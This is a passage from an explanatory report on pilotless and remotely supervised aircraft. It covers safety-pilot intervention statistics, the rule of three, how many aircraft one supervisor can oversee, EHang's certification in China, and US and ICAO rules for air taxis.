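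Merlin's next plan is closer to passenger flight. In November, *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026) reported on a planned $500,000 demonstration of uncrewed medical evacuation in Morocco. In real use, the aircraft would carry wounded passengers, none of whom could fly it.

| Flight | On board | On the ground | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-MAX, Afghanistan, 2011–2014 | Nobody | Operators at military bases | About 1,900 sorties, one crash |
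| Black Hawk, Kentucky, February 2022 | Nobody | Test crew | 30 minutes, no accident |
| Reliable, Hollister, 2023 | Nobody | Pilot 50 miles away | About 12 minutes, no accident |
| Merlin, Oshkosh, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | One automatic landing |
| Joby, eastbound crossing, September 2026 | Safety pilot | Supervisors in California and South Carolina | 3,199 miles, no control inputs by the safety pilot |
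| Reliable, Albuquerque, October 2026 | Safety pilot | Pilot in California | Automated flight at a busy airport |

### No intervention and no need for one

A flight on which the safety pilot never intervenes was not necessarily safe, because the pilot may have missed a problem that happened to end well. For example, the aircraft might pass too close to a small aeroplane that neither the computer nor the pilot detects. The flight would be recorded as having no interventions, although on a slightly different course the two aircraft could have collided and killed everyone on board.

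The opposite error is common too. A cautious pilot may take over because an approach looks odd, even though the computer would have corrected it a second later. Engineers can replay the flight in a simulator to estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on how realistic the simulator is.

A safety pilot can also help without touching the controls, by spotting traffic, talking to a controller or telling the ground crew that the engine sounds rough. Joby's figure of zero covers only the person on board. If the supervisors on the ground chose the detours around thunderstorms, the flight shows that a computer and a remote human can handle bad weather together, but not that the computer can do it alone.

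The lack of a crash is weak evidence about the automation, since the safety pilot was there to prevent one. A complete record of what every human did and why is better evidence. It should include the times when somebody took the controls, as well as ground commands, warnings, radio calls and faults that a backup system handled.

### The rule of three

Even if nobody needed to intervene, a short record can't rule out a high failure rate. Suppose failures happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per flight hour. The chance of getting through *n* hours without one is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

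e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). The actual rate may be far lower.

In 2025, Joby's Caravan flew 43 hours of automated operations during a US Air Force exercise around Hawaii, according to NextGenDefense. A safety pilot was aboard each flight, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* reports that "no manual inputs were required". If that is accurate, the 95% upper bound on the rate of necessary interventions is 3 ÷ 43, or about 0.07 per hour, so the record is still compatible with an aircraft that needs its safety pilot to intervene once every 14 hours.

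The Reaper has a Class A mishap about once every 43,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that a converted Caravan does at least as well, a company would need to fly it for about 129,000 hours without a comparable accident. An aircraft that had accidents 100 times as often as the Reaper would still have about a 90% chance of flying 43 hours without one.

Counting hours also overstates the evidence about landings. The 43 hours came from six sorties, and a return ferry trip accounted for 4,925 of the roughly 7,000 miles, so much of the flying was cruising over the ocean. If each sortie ended in one landing, there were six successful landings. The simple rule is inaccurate for such a small number, but the exact calculation (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) gives a 95% upper bound of 39% on the failure rate per landing. Nobody thinks the Caravan fails anywhere near that often, but that confidence comes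 from what engineers know about its design and earlier tests, not from these six landings.

Joby could add the 2026 crossing to the total. Its published stops imply at least four more landings, and at the average speed of the Pacific flights the trip would have taken about 20 hours. That would bring the total to 63 hours, and the bound falls to one necessary intervention every 21 hours. But pooling the flights assumes that Joby didn't change the system in between, which seems unlikely after a year of development. The calculation is also meaningless if a company publicises the flights that needed no intervention and says little about the others.

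Merlin's hundreds of flights would be more informative if the company published how many required the safety pilot to intervene. If there were no interventions in 300 flights, for example, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate would be about 1% per flight.

### A bridge to uncrewed flight

These numbers are a good argument for optional piloting, because a company needs a way to accumulate flight hours. A fleet of 100 cargo aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would reach 129,000 hours in under 16 months. With pilots on board, the aircraft could earn money while the company gathers data and corrects faults.

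Interventions also happen more often than crashes, so they reveal problems sooner. If pilots have to correct the same kind of landing five times, engineers can fix the fault before anyone flies without a pilot. The company can automate one task at a time, perhaps starting with cruise and leaving radio calls until last. Because the Caravan is an established design, most of the uncertainty is in the new equipment.

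The objection is that removing the pilot changes the system the company has been testing. The aircraft loses someone who can look around and smell smoke. With a pilot aboard, a lost link is mostly an inconvenience, and the pilot may well end the test by taking the controls. The computer might therefore never have had to complete its lost-link plan in bad weather or with a second fault. The ground crew may also pay less attention if they know someone on board will catch their mistakes.

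A safety pilot can also make things worse, and the override equipment can fail, so removing both would prevent some accidents. But nobody can assume that this would offset the accidents a pilot would have prevented, particularly since the two kinds of accident probably happen in quite different situations.

Better tests can narrow the gap. The safety pilot can stay silent and leave the controls alone unless there is real danger, while engineers deliberately cut the link and let the aircraft follow its stored plan through landing. They can also simulate sensor failures under the same conditions. After that, the aircraft still has to fly many hours with the seat empty, preferably carrying cargo over thinly populated land. Freight companies have a commercial reason to do this. In August 2026, the helicopter operator Bristow flew Elroy Air's uncrewed Chaparral on cargo demonstrations in Louisiana,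 according to AIN.

A record of cargo flights would apply most directly to the same aircraft flying similar routes with passengers. It would be less useful for judging a battery-powered air taxi that takes off vertically and flies low over a city. The passenger aircraft of Wisk and EHang have no pilot's controls, so those companies can't use a safety pilot in the finished aircraft.

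## One supervisor for several aircraft

Moving the pilot from the cabin to the ground frees a seat, but the company still has to pay the pilot. Companies such as Wisk therefore want each remote pilot to supervise several aircraft. The number of aircraft per remote pilot, or supervision ratio, affects both the price of a ticket and how soon an aircraft in trouble gets attention.

### What a higher ratio saves

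Even with one remote pilot per aircraft, a company saves some money because the pilot doesn't occupy a seat the company could sell, and can start another flight while the first aircraft recharges. But the company also has to pay for ground stations and command links, and it still needs one pilot for every aircraft in flight. "Without requiring one pilot to each aircraft, it lowers the operating costs," Annie Cheng, a programme manager at Wisk, told Brinkmann, a reporter for Aerospace America.

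NASA's second motive is a possible shortage of pilots. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, attribute the agency's work on large uncrewed freight aircraft to pilot shortages and growing demand for air cargo.

Suppose a remote pilot costs $120 an hour, and each aircraft carries four passengers on ten-minute flights. These are round numbers for illustration.

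| Aircraft per supervisor | Supervision cost per flight hour | Cost per passenger on a full flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $5.00 |
| 3 | $40 | $1.67 |
| 10 | $12 | $0.50 |
| 20 | $6 | $0.25 |

Having each supervisor oversee three aircraft instead of one saves $3.33 a passenger. Increasing that number from three to 20 saves only another $1.42, so the financial case for very high ratios is much weaker.

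The Air Force would see the same diminishing returns. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis at the Air Force's graduate school, estimated how many fewer Predator pilots the service would need if each could fly several aircraft. Two aircraft per pilot would save 45% of the pilots, three would save 60% and four would save 67%. These savings are smaller than the 50%, 67% and 75% that simple division gives, because some missions would still need a pilot to themselves. The estimate assumed that pilots could cope with the work.

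Standby pilots reduce the saving further. If each supervisor handles three aircraft and the company keeps one standby pilot for every three supervisors, it employs four people for nine aircraft. That is 2.25 aircraft per person instead of three, which raises the cost of supervision from $40 to $53 per flight hour.

### The fan-out estimate

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem for ground robots. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) proposed a way to estimate *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

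Their estimate depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", since nobody can see exactly when a person is thinking about a robot.) The share of a person's attention that one robot takes up is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

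fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an aircraft can fly unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While the supervisor deals with one aircraft, the other nine fly unattended.

This works only if the aircraft need help one at a time. In practice, requests bunch up and some aircraft have to wait. The supervisor also has to work out what is happening each time. Olsen and Goodrich call this context acquisition and think it probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If it adds 30 seconds to each request, the fan-out falls to 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 7.

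A standard queueing model shows how long the aircraft would wait for help. It assumes that the supervisor handles one aircraft at a time, and that the time between requests and the time needed to handle each one vary randomly around their averages.

| Aircraft | Average wait if help takes 1 minute | Average wait if help takes 1.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 5 | 31 seconds | 1 minute 14 seconds |
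| 10 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes 11 seconds |

With ten aircraft, 30 seconds of reorientation more than doubles the wait. Even if the wait were only two minutes, an aircraft that lost its engine at 1,000 feet and sank as fast as the drone at Nogales would reach the ground before the supervisor could help.

A supervisor can put emergencies first only after finding out which request is the emergency. A computer could rank the requests, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor ranking may be worse than checking every robot in turn, because it can keep sending the supervisor back to a robot that is beyond help. With automatic ranking, the supervisor may also take longer to reorient because they don't know why the computer picked that robot.

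A more basic difference between robots and aircraft is the effect of waiting. The robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example loses only time when it stops at a rock and waits, whereas a battery-powered air taxi uses up its reserves.

Fan-out also becomes misleading when the automation is very good. If an aircraft needs five minutes of help every ten hours, the formula gives a fan-out of 121. A supervisor might well have time for the routine work of 121 aircraft, but that figure is little help in predicting whether the supervisor could handle emergencies on two of them at once.

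### When two aircraft need help at once

Suppose each aircraft has a 1% chance of needing help in any five-minute interval, and that the aircraft's problems are independent. If *p* is this chance and *n* is the number of aircraft, the chance that at least two need help in the same interval is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The middle term is the chance that no aircraft needs help, and the last is the chance that exactly one does. A 12-hour operating day contains 144 intervals.

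| Aircraft per supervisor | Chance in one interval | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | Once in 23 days |
| 10 | 0.43% | About three times in five days |
| 20 | 1.69% | More than twice a day |

The supervisor with 20 aircraft faces simultaneous requests 57 times as often as the one with three, despite having fewer than seven times as many aircraft. This happens because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of aircraft, from three pairs with three aircraft to 190 with 20.

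For the company as a whole, the difference is smaller, because assigning fewer aircraft to each supervisor means having more supervisors who could get two requests at once. If a fleet of 60 aircraft had 20 supervisors with three aircraft each, one of the 20 would get two requests at the same time a little less than once a day. With three supervisors handling 20 aircraft each, this would happen about seven times a day across the fleet.

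Letting supervisors share the aircraft also helps. When one supervisor is busy, another who is free can take the next request, so three people sharing 30 aircraft should cope better than three people with ten each. Researchers write this arrangement as *m:N*, for *m* people and *N* aircraft. But the person who steps in may know nothing about the flight.

### When the whole fleet needs help

Aircraft that fly over the same city don't fail independently. A thunderstorm can close every route on one side of town, and a link outage, a software fault or a blocked landing site can affect many aircraft at once.

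Suppose a shared event of this kind happens in one interval out of 1,000, or about once a week. For a supervisor with ten aircraft, the chance that at least two need help at once hardly changes, because that was already common. But five or more would need help at once only about once in 800 years if their problems were independent, whereas the shared event makes all ten need help at once about once a week.

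If the supervisor spends one minute on each aircraft, the last of three waits two minutes, the last of ten waits nine, and the last of 20 waits 19. On ten-minute flights, most of those 20 would have reached their destinations, or run into the problem, before the supervisor got to them. Sharing the aircraft among several supervisors doesn't help much here because all of them are busy.

Driverless cars have already sent remote staff more requests than they could promptly handle. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once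 that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. The company eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages, but they failed with a larger fleet and a larger outage. A trial with a few air taxis could give false reassurance in the same way.

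The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The same power cut that led the cars to request help may therefore have made it harder for some of them to connect to anyone, a problem that more staff would not have solved.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy at Stanford University, points out that some of the stranded cars were blocking others. Remote staff might have had to move them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. Air taxis would have a similar problem if one command to "land at the nearest site" diverted ten of them to a site with two landing pads.

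Waymo mainly responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they request help less often. That approach seems right for aircraft too, and they need it more, because a car can stop if nobody responds. The automation has to handle events likely to affect several aircraft at once, including loss of the link, without human help. A company can also limit the number of aircraft in the air to the number that can divert and land at the same time.

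### One pilot for four Predators

In September 2005, an Air Force test unit in Nevada had one pilot fly two Predators at once on two days, then four at once on the next two, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The multi-aircraft control system flew its first combat sortie over Iraq in March 2006. According to Dumboski's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (2006), the pilot would actively work with one aircraft while the other three circled near stationary targets. Pilots were then training with three aircraft, and a squadron officer expected them to reach four by January 2007.

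Flying several aircraft from one station didn't become normal practice. SatNews reported that in May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, said the service still used one crew for each Predator and called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating". Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm* described the four-aircraft station as "seldom used operationally". A manager at General Atomics later told Janes, a defence publisher, that the Air Force had not adopted the company's system.

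None of them explains why, but McGrogan and Schneider offer a plausible reason. They used interviews with pilots in North Dakota to build a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks, and added up the mental workload when tasks overlapped. They also set a threshold above which a pilot's performance might suffer over time. On a demanding mission with one aircraft, the workload exceeded that threshold about a tenth of the time.

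With one or two aircraft on routine surveillance, the modelled pilot stayed below the threshold. Higher ratios were harder.

| Aircraft per pilot | Time above the threshold, all on routine surveillance | Time above the threshold, one with a sudden demanding task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

Most of the extra workload came from conflicts between tasks, such as when the pilot had to look at two screens at once, or type commands for one aircraft while flying another with the stick. When three tasks overlapped, these conflicts accounted for about three-quarters of the workload.

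These figures probably overstate the difficulty, because a real pilot would postpone some tasks or pass them to someone else, and the modelled pilot never does. But the averages also look better than they should, because they include quiet changeovers, when a pilot briefs or is briefed on each aircraft separately. Changeovers took up 40% of the shift with four aircraft, against 20% with one. An air taxi company could avoid much of this changeover time by letting each short flight finish under its original supervisor.

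A quiet Air Force mission can become busy without warning. A prototype station therefore had a second pilot's seat, so that an on-call pilot could take over an aircraft in an emergency. General Atomics' later system, intended for transit flights and routine surveillance, also relies on handovers. If one of the aircraft has to carry out a strike, the pilot passes it to a separate ground station with its own crew, according to UAS Vision. The Air Force then still needs spare crews and stations, and the handover comes just when the aircraft is needed for a strike.

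The savings were also modest. Putting one pilot in charge of four Predators reduced the crews from 12 people to nine, because each aircraft kept its own sensor operator and intelligence coordinator. An air taxi needs neither, so the pilot is a much larger part of its crew cost. This may be why air taxi companies care more about the ratio of aircraft to pilots than the Air Force does.

The Air Force is still working towards having one operator control several aircraft. In December 2023, one pilot and one sensor operator in New Mexico flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Ordinary ground stations handled the take-offs and landings. In between, the crew changed where the aircraft circled and carried out a climb and a descent. This shows that the software can control three Reapers, but half an hour of basic manoeuvres is poor evidence about emergencies.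 Officials also want one operator to be able to control several of the Reaper's successors, according to Breaking Defense.

An air taxi's routes are more predictable than a Predator's missions, which should make supervision easier. But air taxis land far more often. A supervisor who always had three aircraft in the air on ten-minute flights would oversee a landing every three minutes and 20 seconds. With 20 aircraft, there would be a landing every 30 seconds, too many for anyone to watch properly.

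### NASA's research and the Wisk simulation

NASA has studied remote supervision with small drones, imaginary cargo flights and simulated air taxis. At its Langley Research Center in Virginia, researchers flew five drones at once, although each supervisor watched only one. They then simulated supervision of several aircraft and showed people mock-up displays for up to ten aircraft. The researchers presented their findings in January 2026, and Aerospace America reported them.

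The participants said they would not be able to monitor several vehicles at once, so they would have to leave routine flying to the automation and deal with problems one at a time. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

The study suggests that ten aircraft are too many for a display designed for four, but it doesn't establish a limit at four. The ten-aircraft displays were static pictures, and participants gave opinions about them instead of handling ten flights. A consultant who attended the talk went a little beyond this evidence in concluding that more than four aircraft would be a problem. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

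The July 2026 simulation of one supervisor overseeing three aircraft linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to a NASA air traffic control simulator nearby, according to Wisk (2026). Over four days, Wisk's own supervisors handled flights on fixed routes under instrument flight rules between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart. NASA provided the air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures and spoke to the supervisors. Other simulated traffic shared the airspace.

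Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together. Some were routine, and in others an aircraft had to abandon its approach and land elsewhere. Cheng told Brinkmann that the supervisors also faced more than one emergency at once, which is the most useful thing to test.

The researchers measured how quickly the supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks were delayed, and how well the supervisors knew what was happening. They also measured workload with two questionnaires. On NASA's Task Load Index, people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. On the ten-level Bedford scale, they rate mainly how much spare capacity they had left.

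Neither Wisk nor NASA appears to have published results for any of these measures by early December 2026. Brinkmann reports that Wisk declined to say how many flights it had simulated, though the company says the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of its ratio. It may be right, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how many supervisors took part, how many emergencies they faced and what went wrong. Even if the supervisors had handled 100 double emergencies without a serious mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

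Wisk's supervisors presumably knew the system well and expected something to go wrong during a four-day test, so they may have reacted faster than a supervisor would in the third year of uneventful shifts.

Communication may limit how many aircraft one person can supervise as much as flying does. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* summarises research on teams supervising many drones, in which communication affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. In the Predator model, workload also spiked when radio calls and chat messages arrived during other tasks. On the Bay Area routes, one supervisor had to answer controllers on behalf of three aircraft. A controller who gets no reply can't tell whether the supervisor has lost the link or is busy with another flight. Wisk hopes that digital messages will eventually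 replace some of this voice communication.

Researchers at Oregon State University tested pilots supervising drones for disaster response. The pilots wore an eye tracker and sensors that recorded signs of strain, such as changes in heart rate, and rated their own workload on a seven-point scale. According to the university's *Drones for disaster response*, they supervised four drones successfully even in complex situations. They did worse when other aircraft entered the airspace, especially when two came in at the same time from distant locations, so that two drones needed attention in different places. This could happen on an ordinary day over a busy city.

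## Pilotless passenger services and the rules they must meet

Before one supervisor can look after several air taxis, a regulator has to let a company carry passengers with no pilot on board. China has gone furthest, with its regulator certifying a pilotless passenger aircraft and companies to operate it, but the public still can't buy tickets. In the United States, according to AIN, the FAA had not issued a type certificate for any eVTOL (an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically), even a piloted one, by 1 December 2026.

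### The separate approvals

A passenger service needs several approvals, although companies often announce "certification" as if it were a single event. US military and border drones operate without most of these approvals.

| Approval | What the regulator checks | Do US military and border drones need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets the safety rules | No; the agency judges the design itself |
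| Production approval | The factory can build copies that match the design | No |
| Airworthiness certificate | An individual aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly | No; the agency vouches for its own aircraft |
| Operator certificate | The company has the staff, procedures and maintenance to run the service | No |
| Remote-pilot licence | The person on the ground is competent | Not automatically; the agency sets its own standards, and the FAA can add conditions |
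| Airspace access | The aircraft can fly in a given place without endangering others | Yes, in civil airspace |

The irregular approval of the Nogales pilot shows what can go wrong when an agency oversees itself. Civil licensing can also fail, but it requires someone outside the company to sign the licence.

A company that gets one approval isn't guaranteed the next. It may have a certified aircraft but too few trained staff, or an operator certificate but no permission to fly where its customers want to go.

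### How China certified the EH216-S

EHang's EH216-S has two seats, 16 rotors and no flight controls in the cabin. It can fly about 30 kilometres at up to 130 kilometres an hour, according to the Anhui news outlet 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行｜科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026). An EHang executive told 闫 that the aircraft can keep flying safely if some of its rotors fail.

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) had no airworthiness standard for a passenger aircraft without a pilot, so it published special conditions for this one design in February 2022. They covered the ground station and the data link as well as the structure, batteries and flight controls. The CAAC issued the type certificate in October 2023, an airworthiness certificate that December and a production certificate in April 2024. *China's EHang Is 'Fast Tracking' Autonomous Air Taxis Globally* (Daleo, 2026) notes that no other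 pilotless passenger eVTOL had received these three certificates before.

Regulators, including the FAA, often write special requirements for unusual aircraft. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those requirements are as strict as the rules for an ordinary helicopter.

In March 2025, the CAAC issued its first two operator certificates for pilotless passenger aircraft to EHang's own operating company in Guangzhou and to Hey Airlines, a joint venture between EHang and the city of Hefei. A holder may offer paid passenger flights within an approved area, according to 凤凰网's *亿航智能裁员风波背后* (2026).

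That area is small for now. In Hefei, the aircraft flies a fixed sightseeing route that begins and ends at the same pad in Luogang Park. Hey Airlines wants to add routes between places once it has the airspace and the permits. A sightseeing loop is a sensible first step because the staff always deal with the same pad, obstacles and few emergency landing sites. But it leaves out much of what makes a city air taxi difficult, such as arriving at a busy site that another aircraft may be blocking.

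### What the ground centre can command

On 3 August 2026, reporters at Luogang Park saw an EH216-S start all its rotors on command, climb slowly, fly its planned route and land, all without anyone steering it with a stick.

EHang has said that staff at its command centre monitor each aircraft over a mobile-phone network and can intervene in an emergency, for example by ordering it to hover, return or land early. If so, the EH216-S is a remotely piloted aircraft in ICAO's terms, although EHang calls it autonomous.

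It is less clear whether staff can also move the aircraft around an obstacle, send it to a landing place that isn't in its stored plan, or overrule the computer when they disagree with it. The ability to overrule the computer would have mattered in several of the drone accidents described earlier. The CAAC presumably knows the answers from its certification work, but a passenger can't infer them from the certificates.

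### Certificates but no ticket sales

EHang had planned to start selling sightseeing tickets in Guangzhou and Hefei in March 2026. On 14 July, staff at the Hefei site told a reporter that public sales had not begun, and the reporter saw no test flights that day. Both sites were regularly flying employees and invited guests, according to 凤凰网.

Three weeks later, the trial was still mainly for invited customers and the media. Jiang Chuanjin, who handles government and legal affairs at Hey Airlines, told 大皖新闻 that the airworthiness certificate shows the product meets its design requirements, but that safe operation also depends on people, surroundings and management. The company had no comparable service anywhere to copy, so it had to create its staff training, insurance, maintenance standards and emergency plans from scratch.

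Some articles suggested otherwise. Moran (2026), in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, wrote on 30 July that sightseeing tickets for pilotless two-seaters were already on sale in two Chinese cities. The accounts of reporters who went to the site are better evidence, and EHang agreed with them. The mistake is understandable because EHang had announced a launch date and its aircraft and operators had every certificate.

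On 25 August, EHang withdrew its 2026 revenue forecast of 600 million yuan. Its chief executive, Hu Huazhi, blamed a serious accident in late June, when a light sport aircraft crashed with a pilot on board. Regulators then became more cautious about the whole industry, which delayed approval in Hefei, according to 吴 (2026) in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also dates this caution to late June.

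That accident can't explain the whole delay, since the March launch date had passed three months before it. In July, EHang said it was working to meet additional operating and safety requirements from the CAAC, but did not say what they were. They presumably cover risks that the existing certificates did not resolve.

The stall seems to have continued into the autumn. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* called it indefinite. AIN's review of the year, which is mostly about the United States, stated that nobody bought an eVTOL air taxi ticket in 2026.

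EHang is also trying to start services abroad through its Global Fast Track Program, which began in August with Sri Lanka. Another country's regulator would validate the Chinese certificates instead of examining the aircraft from scratch. EHang thinks a country could then go from evaluation to introduction in as little as four months. Countries routinely validate each other's type certificates, so this is reasonable for the aircraft. It is riskier for the service, because the CAAC has not yet allowed public sales in China and a foreign regulator would have little operating experience to rely on.

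### How many flights carried people

EHang's flight totals are hard to interpret. A day after 闫 reported the 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei, *Testbetrieb für Passagierflüge in geringer Flughöhe tritt in Hefei in eine* (陈, 2026) gave the same number but described them only as safe flights. "Passenger flights" could therefore mean flights by a passenger aircraft, whether or not anyone was aboard.

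The number also fits poorly with an earlier one. In early August, 大皖新闻 reported just over 3,000 flights for Hefei and Guangzhou together. Even if all of those were in Hefei, the city would have needed about 2,000 more by 5 September to reach 5,000, or 60 a day. That seems like too many for a trial with invited guests. Perhaps the August figure was out of date, or the two figures measure different things. Over the year and a half or so of trial flights, 5,000 is about nine a day, which is believable.

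Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) gives a much larger total for the EH216-S, nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. 吴 gives the same figure for the whole EH216 series, which includes firefighting and cargo versions. Many of these flights must have been tests without passengers.

EHang does not appear to have published how many of its flights carried people. Some certainly did, since the company reports an average passenger satisfaction score of 4.94 out of 5 from the two Chinese sites. For Hefei, the figure of 5,000 flights by early September is best treated as an upper limit on the number that carried passengers.

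The totals are weak evidence of safety in any case. By the rule of three, 5,000 flights without an accident would still be compatible with an accident rate as high as one in about 1,700 flights. A total of "safe flights" doesn't show whether there were also unsafe ones.

### Wisk's application to the FAA

Wisk's Generation 6 air taxi has four passenger seats and a wing, and it too has no controls in the cabin. On its first flight, it took off vertically, hovered and made some stabilised manoeuvres at Wisk's test site in Hollister, California, according to Australian Flying. Wisk planned to work on hovering, landing and low-speed stability before trying higher speeds and the transition between vertical and forward flight.

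Wisk cites more than 1,750 test flights of its five earlier generations of aircraft. Those flights can't be counted in the Generation 6's own record because it is a different aircraft, though they must have taught Wisk's engineers a lot.

In October 2026, Wisk opened a 100-foot-square test landing pad at Hollister's public airport. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) describes a programme that lasts until early 2028, so a type certificate before 2028 looks unlikely. A Bell 206 helicopter will first carry Wisk's sensors with a pilot on board. The Generation 6 will then hover at the pad and later practise harder manoeuvres. Transceivers on the pad should help the aircraft navigate in low or zero visibility. Wisk also plans to land without GPS, which an air taxi might have to do if somebody jammed the signal.

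Wisk will probably have a new owner by then. Archer Aviation, which is developing an air taxi with a pilot on board, expects to complete its purchase of Wisk from Boeing by the end of 2026.

The FAA has no ready-made airworthiness standard for aircraft of this kind. For the piloted air taxis of Joby and Archer, it chose a set of requirements for each design and published them for comment. For Wisk's aircraft, it must also decide how to test software that does the pilot's work, how reliable the ground station and link must be, and which commands a supervisor needs.

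### US operating rules assume a pilot on board

Even with a type certificate, Wisk would have trouble finding rules to operate under. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* states that the agency has finished updating its regulations for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and use wings in forward flight, but this is true only for aircraft with a pilot on board. The main rule, from 2024, covers how pilots qualify and which existing aeroplane or helicopter rules they should follow. It doesn't specify what a supervisor on the ground must be able to do. The EH216-S couldn't use the powered-lift rules even with a pilot, because it has no wings.

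A company that carries paying passengers also needs an operator certificate. The FAA wrote its rules for charter and air taxi companies, known as Part 135, for flights with pilots in the cockpit, so Wisk would need exemptions from some of them or new rules.

The proposed drone rule known as Part 108 won't fill this gap because it excludes carrying people. The final version also missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by an executive order, a delay that DroneXL (2026) attributes mainly to a dispute about right of way. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The FAA sent its final text to the White House for review on 10 July, according to Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. That text was not yet public, so the exclusion could in theory have changed, but an extension to passengers would be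 very surprising.

Part 108 would take a new approach to supervision. Each company would name an operations supervisor with final authority over the safe operation of all its drones, as Pilot Institute explains. Flight coordinators would oversee individual flights. Low-risk work such as parcel delivery would need only a permit, while operations with larger, faster or more numerous drones would need a certificate. The FAA would judge case by case any proposals to fly several drones at once, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

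In ordinary aviation, the pilot in command has final authority over one flight and usually knows it in detail. An operations supervisor could have final authority over 50 flights without watching any of them. This may be acceptable for parcels, but on a passenger flight it would leave nobody with both detailed knowledge of the flight and final authority over it, unless the FAA gave the flight coordinator much more authority.

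### The eVTOL Integration Pilot Program

The FAA hopes to learn from real flights before it writes more rules. Under the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which began with an executive order in June 2025, state and local governments work with manufacturers and operators to fly useful missions before the aircraft have type certificates. In March 2026, the government chose eight projects, which now cover 28 states.

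Beta Technologies flew the programme's first missions in July, when two of its electric aeroplanes relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. These aeroplanes use a runway, so they aren't eVTOLs, despite the programme's name. Other aircraft have carried medicines and disaster-response equipment. Bristow's cargo demonstrations, described earlier, were the programme's first flights without a pilot on board.

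According to AIN, the manufacturers testing autonomous flight in the programme are Elroy Air, Joby and Reliable Robotics. Joby and Reliable kept safety pilots on board. Wisk is a partner in the Texas project and plans to supply data from its pad in Hollister.

The FAA should therefore learn a good deal from the programme about routes, landing sites and coordination with controllers. So far, the programme has produced little direct evidence about passengers in an aircraft that nobody on board can fly.

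The rules for landing sites also don't yet cover aircraft without a pilot on board. On 22 October, the FAA published draft design standards for vertiports, the pads and buildings that air taxis will use. It expects to finish them in summer 2027. The FAA will issue guidance on pilotless aircraft later, after more research. Until then, an airport that expects such aircraft has to consult its local FAA office.

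### What ICAO's new standards leave out

ICAO's operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft, Annex 6, Part IV, have applied since 26 November 2026. For an international flight, ICAO now requires a remote-pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate, which ICAO compares to an airline's. A company can therefore no longer treat an international drone flight as a special project with improvised paperwork.

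Part IV does not cover pilotless air taxis. According to a working paper by ICAO (2025), Part IV excludes carrying people, fully autonomous aircraft and operations, airspace at very low altitude, and flights above 60,000 feet. An air taxi with passengers falls under the first exclusion. It might also fall under the second if its ground staff can't intervene, and perhaps the third if it flies very low.

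The Annex 8 airworthiness standards described earlier are part of the same framework, which doesn't yet provide for anyone in the cabin. They are therefore a poor basis for approving the cabin, but an air taxi designer could reasonably use them as a starting point for the ground equipment.

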